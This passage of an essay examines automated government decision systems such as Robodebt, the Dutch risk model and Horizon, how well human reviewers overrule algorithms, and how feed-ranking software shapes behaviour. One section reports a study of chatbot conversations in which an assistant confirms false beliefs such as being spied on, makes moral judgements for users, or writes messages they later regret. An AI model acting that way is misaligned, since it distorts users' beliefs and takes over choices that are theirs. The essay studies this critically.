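| Robodebt | Ministers seeking savings, and officials who chose averaging | Department staff and debt collectors | Recipients with old payslips or the confidence to appeal | The department and ministers |
| Dutch risk model | The tax authority | Officials reviewing flagged files | Parents, but courts upheld the strict rule until 2019 | The tax authority |
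| MiDAS | The unemployment agency | The agency, which took wages and tax refunds | Claimants who saw the notice in time | The agency |
| Horizon | The Post Office | Its investigators, then criminal courts | Defendants, without the fault records | The Post Office, though branches needed it to trade |
| Exam grades | The education secretary and Ofqual | Universities | Schools, on narrow grounds | The education secretary and Ofqual |
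| Diella | The prime minister | No one has to | The opposition and losing bidders, in court | The prime minister |

The exam formula lasted four days after its results came out. MiDAS decided cases by itself for 22 months. Robodebt ran for four years and four months, and the Dutch model for over seven years. The Post Office relied on Horizon's figures for about twenty years before the High Court's ruling, although it had largely stopped prosecuting people by 2015.

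More complicated software did not last longer. The exam formula used much harder mathematics than Robodebt, and Horizon mostly added and subtracted. The exam grades differed because hundreds of thousands of pupils, including the children of journalists and members of parliament, received them on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected. Sub-postmasters faced their shortfalls one at a time, and helpline staff told many of them that nobody else was having trouble. Robodebt recipients also dealt with their debts alone, and many were ashamed to tell an old employer that they had been on benefits.

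The institutions that stopped these systems also differed. Public protest was enough to stop the exam grading system, but intense press coverage of Robodebt in early 2017 led only to a pause, and the scheme survived until a court was about to rule. In the Dutch case, journalists and members of parliament succeeded where the courts had failed for years. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) says that the failings involved all branches of government, but that the country's safeguards eventually worked. That verdict is generous, since the safeguards took most of a decade to work. Other systems may have run for longer without anyone finding out.

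### Did the machines rule?

These cases can be read as people handing their judgement to machines. The Royal Commission gave this reading some support when it called the removal of the human element from Robodebt "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. A Dutch official who saw a high score without reasons could do little except look harder for something wrong. In the Horizon trials, judges and juries who had nothing to gain from a false conviction believed the software over the defendant.

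The rival reading is that officials and ministers used the machines to avoid answering for their own choices. Melman's complaint that people are captives "only of other men" applies well to Robodebt. Lawyers had warned its designers before anyone wrote the software. In 2015 the department ran a manual version, in which staff also relied on the tax figures when people failed to reply, so the unlawful rule did not depend on a computer. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, also evaded responsibility in August 2020, when he told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. His education secretary had instructed Ofqual to keep grades in line with earlier years, and the formula did so.

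For the people in charge, the evidence favours the second reading. In all five cases that reached the public, somebody had the power to stop the system and eventually did, so these were not losses of control in the strict sense. The Horizon inquiry found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the software could be wrong while the organisation maintained that its figures were always accurate. The Dutch affair fits this reading less well. The University of Antwerp lists legal, political and social causes alongside machine learning, and parliament and the courts had each contributed to the harsh treatment of parents before any model scored them.

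But evasion works only if other people defer to the output. Ministers could point to Robodebt's debts because collectors pursued them, and the Post Office could prosecute because courts accepted its printouts. So lower down, the software did have authority in practice. Automation also increased the scale. Officers had once reviewed about 20,000 files a year, and Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week. To match that with paper files, a dishonest department would have needed about fifty times as many compliance officers, some of whom would probably have noticed that the debts were false and complained.

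The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review. It also recommended that departments explain the process in plain language and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and it proposed a body to audit such systems. An expert could have found Robodebt's error quickly by checking the averaging rule against one casual worker's payslips. Published rules would help less with a model like the Dutch one, since its designers did not write down why a low income should count against anyone.

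Governments have been slow to learn from these cases. The Dutch privacy regulator said in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed", according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). NL Times reported that in May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

An Australian finding from August 2025 fits neither reading well. The Ombudsman examined the software that enforces jobseekers' obligations, such as attending appointments. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling their benefit. Nobody updated the software to match, and over the next two years it automatically cancelled the payments of 964 people. This software used fixed rules too, and the officials were not hiding a scheme they knew to be unlawful.

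## Whether human reviewers overrule the machine

Governments often respond to cases like these by requiring an official to approve what the software proposes, a step that Robodebt had removed. This makes a difference only if the official sometimes notices that a proposal is wrong and overrules it. If she approves every proposal, the software keeps its authority in practice, even if the department's rules call it a decision aid.

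Counsellors at Polish job centres rarely overruled their software. From 2014, a program sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to two dozen questions, and the profile determined what help they could get. Counsellors were free to change the profile, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in 0.58 per cent of cases. Some had no time to think about the result, some worried about what their superiors would say, and some assumed that the computer was more objective than they were.

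A careful reviewer will rarely overrule software that is usually right, so a low override rate doesn't prove that people defer blindly. Suppose the benefit office's software proposes 1,000 debt letters, of which 60 are wrong, and a clerk blocks 60. She may have caught every error, or she may have blocked 60 correct letters and let all the wrong ones through. Researchers therefore need to know which outputs people reject as well as how many. The Polish figure doesn't show which ones were rejected, though a program working from two dozen answers would have to be remarkably accurate to need so few corrections.

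### How review breaks down

Time is the simplest problem. A clerk who has to approve 200 letters in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. She can check the name and the sum, but she can't ring an employer. Agreeing usually takes one click, while disagreeing may require a written explanation, so she falls further behind each time she objects. (An AI agent that takes hundreds of steps an hour would leave her even less time.)

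More time won't help a reviewer who has nothing to compare the output with. A clerk who sees only the averaged income and the debt calculated from it can confirm the arithmetic, but won't discover that the claimant was out of work for six months.

Reviewers with independent information can catch some of a machine's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. They hear the caller's allegations and see the family's records, and since 2016 they have also seen a risk score. A software fault caused the system to miscalculate some of the scores. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Staff still missed some of the errors.

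Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked at four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in about 28 per cent of patients. Afterwards, they found them in about 22 per cent of patients when working without it. The study was not a randomised trial, so the two groups of patients may have differed, but the result is worrying for any plan that relies on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes.

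Blame can also affect whether a judge overrules a risk tool. Everyone can see her mistake if she releases a defendant who goes on to commit a violent crime, but nobody finds out if she jails someone who would have behaved well. If the tool recommended the release, she can protect herself by saying she followed it.

The economist Alex Albright tested this idea in Kentucky, where courts have used formulas to predict defendants' behaviour since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In 2011 a new law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges saw the same predictions as before, and only the recommendation was new. The change should not have affected judges who used the tool purely for information, but judges set lenient bail more often in the cases that now carried a lenient recommendation. Albright argues that the recommendation made visible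 mistakes less damaging to judges. The result fits that explanation, but some judges may have been doing what the legislature had asked.

### Judges who went back to their old habits

Kentucky's judges could still depart from the default by giving a reason, and they very often did. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases from the state. Summarizing that work, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) say the release rate would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the recommendations, but it rose by 4. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by the beginning of 2016 and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores.

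In a 2019 paper, Albright found that judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. A human reviewer can therefore add a bias that the recommendation did not contain. In her own study, Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in who stayed in jail once she allowed for different trends across the state's regions. The findings don't directly conflict, because Albright studied the bail that judges set, and a defendant given money bail may still be able to pay it and go free.

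Virginia gave judges risk scores to help them sentence people convicted of felonies. Lawmakers hoped to keep low-risk, non-violent offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the scores changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. In the working paper, they reported that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores received shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

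Judges' leniency toward young defendants makes the Virginia overrides look less like carelessness. Young people reoffend more, so the formula gave them higher scores. But judges tended to be lenient with them, following a long tradition that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime. A judge can agree that a young man is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves a short sentence. She is pursuing an aim that the score leaves out, so her decision looks like an error when measured by reoffending alone. Horkheimer feared that people would stop making this kind of judgement.

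Judges can't always defend their overrides by appealing to other aims, as the Virginia judges could. In one large American city, the law required judges setting bail to consider only the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released. Economists estimated that about 90 per cent of the judges there did worse than the algorithm by that measure when they overrode it. The other 10 per cent did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked.

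The same judge may defer to a risk score in some cases and override it in others. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) describes judges in American pretrial hearings who tended to follow the scores on minor charges but doubted them when the charges were serious. This makes sense for a judge with a crowded court, but it means that people with minor charges, whose cases are the most numerous, get less of her attention.

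Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across eight jurisdictions, notes that the pretrial officers who administer the assessments can override them too. Comparing the judge's decision with the final recommendation would therefore miss any correction an officer had already made.

### What a court allowed in *State v. Loomis*

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included a rating from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret.

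The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. It allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score along with other information, for example when deciding whether a low-risk offender could serve a sentence outside prison. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the decisive factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. They must also give reasons for the sentence that don't depend on the score. Pre-sentence reports that include a score must carry warnings, including that the company keeps its method secret and that some studies had raised concerns about how the tool classified minority offenders.

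These limits depend heavily on judges knowing what influenced their decisions. The judge in Loomis's case later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but neither he nor Loomis could rerun the hearing without the score. Nearly every criminal case has some independent reason for a severe sentence, so a judge influenced by the score could comply with the ruling as easily as one who had ignored it.

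### Experiments with wrong advice

Experimenters can test how advice affects a decision by giving different people different advice about the same case. Several have looked for *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence suggests it is wrong.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three such experiments from the Netherlands in 2023. Participants saw a prediction about how well a teacher would perform, together with evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert.

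The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no difference whether an algorithm or an expert had made the prediction. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. It is a particular danger for human review because reviewers let through the errors that match their prejudices and correct the others. The pattern did not appear in their third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. They suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently broken, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

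The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would override discriminatory advice from an AI. About 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with an AI's advice. Some received advice from an ordinary system that discriminated by gender, and others from one designed to be fair. They followed both equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased, though the participants' own prejudices still affected them. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

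A language model's advice may be harder to resist than a score, because the model can give a fluent argument for a wrong answer. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI and knew that it could make mistakes. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors had an average diagnostic score of about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The trial was small, and the doctors could not examine patients.

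The Dutch experiments compared a machine's advice with an expert's, while the Pakistani trial compared good advice with bad, so their results don't contradict each other. The doctors in the Pakistani trial might have done just as badly with a confident colleague who was wrong. But the same model may advise doctors in thousands of hospitals, so its mistakes could mislead many more of them than one colleague's could.

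Interviews with officials are more reassuring than these trials. Thea Snow asked front-line public servants how they used algorithmic tools and found that most combined them with their own judgement. Some ignored the tools, and few deferred to them. Interviews are a good way to learn why people distrust a tool, but they can miss habitual deference, because someone who defers out of habit may believe she is using her own judgement.

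### Can a rule make people oversee a system?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, drew on evidence of this kind in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), which examined 41 policies that give people a role in overseeing algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, such as recognising when a prediction is wrong. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can answer objections to a faulty system by pointing to the official who supervises it. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can also blame that official.

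*Loomis* fits the second part of the argument quite well. The judges thought their doubts about COMPAS were serious enough to print on every report, but they let courts keep using it, partly because a human judge would make the decision.

A defender of oversight can reply that imperfect reviewers still catch errors that nobody else would. Staff in Allegheny County caught such errors, and the Michigan unemployment agency's fraud findings were wrong much less often when a person was involved. If a state is going to use the software anyway, removing the reviewer could lead to more people being falsely accused.

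But Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that their method of oversight works, and to submit both to public review before they start. He doesn't propose letting the software decide claims alone. The reply is therefore strong only where the state would use the software anyway. If officials adopted a system only because a human check was promised, and the check doesn't work, the promise has done harm. Nobody has shown how often that happens.

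Agencies could produce the evidence Green asks for without waiting for a scandal. Airports already test security staff by inserting images of guns and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags and recording who notices. A benefit office could similarly add fake debts to its clerks' queue and remove them before any letters went out. If the clerks approved nine out of ten of the fakes, the department could no longer describe their approval as a safeguard.

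Courts can also look beyond a person's formal sign-off. European data protection law restricts decisions based *solely* on automated processing, which seems to give companies a reason to add a person who always agrees. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. Having a bank employee formally turn down the loan doesn't necessarily exempt the decision from the rule.

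### When the user is the only reviewer

When someone asks a chatbot for advice in a private conversation, no one else reviews the answer, so that person has to judge it. In a British trial of 2,302 participants by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, 75 per cent of those who had talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships later reported following its advice. The advice was rarely unsafe, so following it was not necessarily a mistake, but it brought no lasting improvement in well-being compared with a control group.

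Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the cases where such reliance might go wrong. They examined 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude models between 12 and 19 December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Since a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, they mostly measured whether a conversation had the *potential* for this:

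- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, as when the assistant confirms that strangers are spying on him.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user leaves moral questions to the assistant, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions that depend on values, for instance by sending a break-up message the assistant wrote.

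The measure deliberately excludes some kinds of dependence. Sharma and colleagues would not call someone disempowered because she can no longer find her way without satellite navigation, unless losing that skill affected her grasp of reality or her ability to act on her values. A patient who trusts a good doctor isn't disempowered either.

Anthropic published approximate rates by severity:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
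|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates vary widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, against less than 1 per cent of those on software development. Users rarely treated Claude as a master or a divine authority, and the severe form of this appeared in about 1 in 3,900 conversations. Most people who handed over a decision evidently did not see Claude that way.

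Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018 per cent, they had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Typically they had sent a message Claude drafted and then regretted it, and some wrote, "It wasn't me." Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

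In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted someone else's value judgements. It stayed high among people who had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

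These ratings matter because developers use human preferences to train models. They usually train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will like, and then reward the assistant for answers that score well. Sharma and colleagues took 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose the best. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as those picked without it, so this preference model did not make the assistant more likely to take over people's decisions, but it did little to reduce that tendency.

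Anthropic stresses that users asked for these answers and that Claude did not push them. This describes the transcripts fairly, but it doesn't settle who is responsible. A company that decides how its assistant responds to "just tell me what to do" has some control over how often people hand over their judgement.

The rates are uncertain because a model classified the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. More than 95 per cent of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a conversation that a person rated moderate and Claude rated severe would count as agreement.

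Such errors matter more when the events are rare. If the classifier wrongly marked just 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent the study reports. The classifiers also misread some conversations in which users ordered Claude to call *them* "Master". Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether people's behaviour had changed or different people had started leaving ratings.

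### What makes people defer or override

The power to override a machine explains little by itself about whether officials use it, since the Polish counsellors and the Kentucky judges both had it. The judges also had a secure position, facts from the hearing and firm views about bail, and nobody penalised them for ignoring a score. The counsellors had little time and worried about their superiors. Officials are likely to defer when they have to justify every departure from the machine's recommendation but never have to justify agreeing with it.

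Overriding the software more often does not always improve decisions. Staff in Allegheny County overrode wrong scores because they knew things about the family that the software had missed, while Kentucky judges overrode the lenient default more often when the defendant was Black. Telling reviewers to trust the software less would probably increase both kinds of override. An agency that wants only the first kind has to give its reviewers better information and then check whom their corrections help.

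This explanation fits chatbot users less well. A woman asking whether to leave her husband knows far more about the marriage than Claude does, can take as long as she likes to decide, and won't be disciplined for ignoring the advice. Yet some people in her position accept the answer at once. They came to the chatbot because they wanted somebody else to decide, so more time or information may not make them more willing to disagree.

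## Ranking and management systems that steer conduct

The software behind a social media feed chooses which posts a person sees and in what order. Unlike a chatbot that she asks what to do, it gives her no advice that she could reject. Companies use similar software to choose a driver's next trip or set a warehouse worker's pace. These systems seldom produce a single decision that a person could appeal, because they adjust what people see or do many times a day.

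### How a ranked feed works

For each post a reader might see, a model estimates the probability that this particular reader will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *p*₁ might be the chance of a like and *w*₁ the weight of a like. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. The model learns the probabilities from people's past behaviour, but the company chooses the weights.

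X, formerly Twitter, published its working ranking weights on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article on the release, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link. Unfavorable reactions have negative weights, such as −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post.

For example, the software might have to rank a neighbour's photo of her new baby against an angry post about a politician. To keep the sums short, this example counts only likes and replies.

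| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply has weight 2 | Score if a reply has weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby photo | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Angry post | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

Raising the weight of a reply from 2 to 5 puts the angry post first, even though the posts and the reader are the same. The order changes at a weight of about 3.3. The formula gives friendly and angry replies the same weight.

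Suppose there is a 3 in 10,000 chance that the reader will report the angry post. That takes 234 × 0.0003, or about 0.07, off its score, and the baby photo is first again. The weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not the number of likes or reports a post has received. X's developers added a note explaining this after some people claimed, following the release, that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. According to Antipov, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would hardly affect the score without a very large weight.

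X then adjusts the scores, for example by multiplying those of posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow by 0.75. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, X also raised the weight of a reply from 5 to 20 for original posts by people who follow each other.

### When the measure replaces the purpose

Winner observed that people begin to work towards whatever a measuring technique registers. Facebook shows how this happens when the measure is part of the software. In January 2018 its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". Software can't measure whether an interaction is meaningful, so engineers awarded points for actions it could count. According to internal documents reported by *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021, a like earned 1 point, a reshare 5 and a substantial comment up to 30.

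Comments were a poor measure of worthwhile exchanges between people from the start, because people comment on things that annoy them. The measure got worse once publishers and politicians adapted to it, with parties provoking arguments to collect comments. One Polish party told Facebook that, because of the change, its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80 per cent negative.

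But Facebook earns its money from advertising, and the documents suggest that it also wanted to stop a decline in posts and comments. The new measure displaced Zuckerberg's announced purpose but may have served the company's commercial one quite well.

Facebook could also correct its measures. It once gave the "angry" reaction five times the weight of a like, but cut that weight to zero in 2020. *The Washington Post* reported that users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before.

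Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how much engagement differs from what people say they want in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed of each of 806 American Twitter users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated the tweets without being told which feed each came from.

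Ranked tweets expressed more anger than chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate difference. They also expressed more hostility towards the other political side (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall (0.06), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones (0.18). So engagement was a passable measure of what people wanted from Twitter in general, but a bad measure of what they wanted from political tweets.

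Ranking posts by what people say they want would not solve everything. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by whether users wanted to see more like them, anger fell. Hostility also fell, but mainly because users saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with a larger pool could find more civil posts from political opponents.

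### Turning the ranking off and on

The largest experiments took place around the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Facebook's parent company, Meta, to study about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. They moved some users from ranked to chronological feeds for three months and left the others' feeds unchanged. Users with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though Facebook users also saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes and their dislike of the other party did not measurably change.

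In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found a possible reason. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. Some had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of turning the ranking on as well as off.

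Turning off the ranked feed had no significant effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta study, but turning it on moved people towards conservative positions. Among users who had started with the chronological feed, 25.2 per cent of those moved to the ranked one thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed. Those who were moved were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

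The ranking showed users more posts by political activists, especially conservative ones, and some users began to follow those accounts. A chronological feed consists of posts from the accounts a person follows, so users who followed the activists still see their posts after switching back. Nearly everyone in the Meta study had used ranked feeds for years, so removing the ranking for three months may have come too late to make a difference.

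This explanation fits the results well, but it isn't certain. Only 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed, and because they had chosen it, they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The effects also seem to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, and X may have changed its ranking since 2023.

A third experiment kept the algorithmic ranking but changed how much participants saw of one kind of post. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) wrote a browser extension that re-ordered X's feed as it loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week during the 2024 presidential campaign, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for some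 of the 1,256 participants and inserted more of them for others.

In the 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters about 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than a control group did, and those who saw more rated them about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare these changes to three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But they measured the changes the day after the experiment, when effects on anger and sadness had already disappeared, and the changes might have faded within a month.

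These results are less contradictory than they look. A chronological feed changes the whole feed at once, so the effect of less incivility may offset the effect of more politics, whereas the browser extension removed about nine-tenths of one kind of post. Piccardi's team also recruited only people who saw a fair amount of politics. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta took emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the Meta study's comparison group did not have an ordinary feed throughout.

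Platforms seem able to reduce hostility without losing much engagement. Piccardi and colleagues detected no significant change in how much people used X or how often they liked and reposted. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports a similar result from a much longer trial, which tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people across three platforms for six months.

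### Why these experiments can't measure a public sphere

Randomised experiments of this kind compare two groups of people living in the same society at the same time. If ranking changes what everybody writes, that change affects both groups, so comparing them does not measure it.

Suppose that ranking has led political parties to make 80 per cent of their posts hostile, when only 50 per cent would otherwise have been. Researchers move half their volunteers to a chronological feed of the parties' latest posts, 80 per cent of which are also hostile. The researchers find no difference between the groups, although ranking has raised the share of hostile posts by 30 percentage points for everyone.

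Short trials also miss effects that develop slowly or reach people who don't use social media. For example, a newspaper may dismiss its local reporters over several years because their stories don't spread, which also affects readers who never use social media. But the lack of evidence doesn't mean these effects are large. Television and political parties may account for much of the hostility.

A better test would change the ranking for a whole country. Facebook did this in October 2017, when it moved posts by news outlets and other organisations out of the main feed in six countries, including Slovakia and Guatemala. The Slovak journalist Filip Struhárik found that Slovakia's sixty largest media pages soon received about a quarter as many likes, comments and shares as before. Facebook ended the trial in March 2018. The trial showed how quickly a company can limit contact between a country's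 press and its readers, but not whether this changed readers' beliefs.

### Software as a manager

Ride-hailing apps do much of a manager's job. The software chooses a driver for a trip, proposes a price and gives him a few seconds to accept. Passengers rate him afterwards, and he can lose his account if his average is low. Other software checks for signs of fraud, such as unusual routes or cancelled trips.

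In 2019 *The Verge* obtained a letter in which Amazon's lawyer explained that the company's software tracked each warehouse worker's speed and automatically generated warnings and dismissals. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in roughly a year. The company said supervisors could override the system.

In February 2025 the OECD published a survey that asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers, but not the workers they supervise, about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates staff. About 90 per cent of American firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan. These figures include programs that only record working hours, so they don't show how many firms let software make decisions such as dismissals. Managers often said the tools improved their decisions,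 but 28 per cent worried that it was unclear who would be accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 per cent couldn't easily follow the software's logic.

On 4 April 2023 drivers won some of their claims against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the evidence. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that the staff's involvement was little more than "a purely symbolic act". It ordered Uber to explain the decisions, and Ola to explain how it used fraud scores and earnings profiles. Uber still did not explain enough, and in October a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

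The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, goes further by requiring a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must also give written reasons and review the decision on request. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional states or predict whether they will join a union. But the person who closes the account might approve whatever the software proposes, as Uber's staff apparently did. The directive also doesn't cover ordinary warehouses. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workplaces in general.

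### Government by profile

The Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy calls this kind of power *algorithmic governmentality*, an idea she set out with Thomas Berns in a 2013 article. "Governmentality" is Michel Foucault's word for governing people by shaping the conditions in which they act. In Rouvroy and Berns's account, organisations collect traces of behaviour, use software to find correlations in them, and use the resulting profiles to anticipate what people will do and alter their surroundings in advance. Unlike a law, which states a rule that a person can understand, dispute or break, a profile requires nothing of her, not even that she know it exists.

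X's formula closely matches this description. It predicts what a reader will do, but has no term for why she does it or whether she would approve of it on reflection. The influence can also be hard to notice. About three-quarters of participants in Piccardi's experiment said the extension had made no difference to their experience of X.

The experiments fit less well with the idea that profiles replace reasons. In Gauthier's study, people changed their views after seeing posts by activists they had chosen to follow. They were reading arguments, and the ranking affected which ones they saw. That is a serious power, but newspaper editors have long had a similar one. The measured effects were also modest.

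People can also work out how such a system behaves and turn it to their advantage. In 2019 a Washington television station filmed Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport who all switched off their apps for a minute or two before flights landed. The software detected a shortage of drivers and raised the fare, and the drivers then switched their apps back on. They had discussed their situation and acted together, which is supposed to be very difficult for people governed only through profiles.

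John Danaher, a legal philosopher in Ireland, makes a narrower argument in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). He holds that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand how they are made. Relying on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy even when the decisions are good. He doubts that societies can easily resist such systems or adapt to them without losing something.

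The managers who can't follow their own software support Danaher's point about understanding. X's release supports it less clearly. Anyone can now read that a reply has ten times the weight of a like, so some of the earlier secrecy was the company's choice. But the probabilities come from a learned model, and nobody can tell why it rates a particular user as likely to reply to a particular post. X also withheld the software that predicts whether posts break its rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Danaher's argument about participation is harder to apply, because he was writing about public bodies and X is a private company. Applying it to X requires the further claim that a platform where a country debates politics has a duty to give its users a say.

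### Who can change the ranking?

The owner of a feed sets its objective and can change it overnight. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, was angry that his tweet about the Super Bowl had drawn fewer views than one by President Biden. About eighty people worked on the problem through the night, and engineers multiplied the ranking scores of Musk's tweets by 1,000. A ride-hailing company can change its pay formula just as quickly. Such changes are hard to describe as technology escaping human control, though competition for users and advertising limits what an owner can change.

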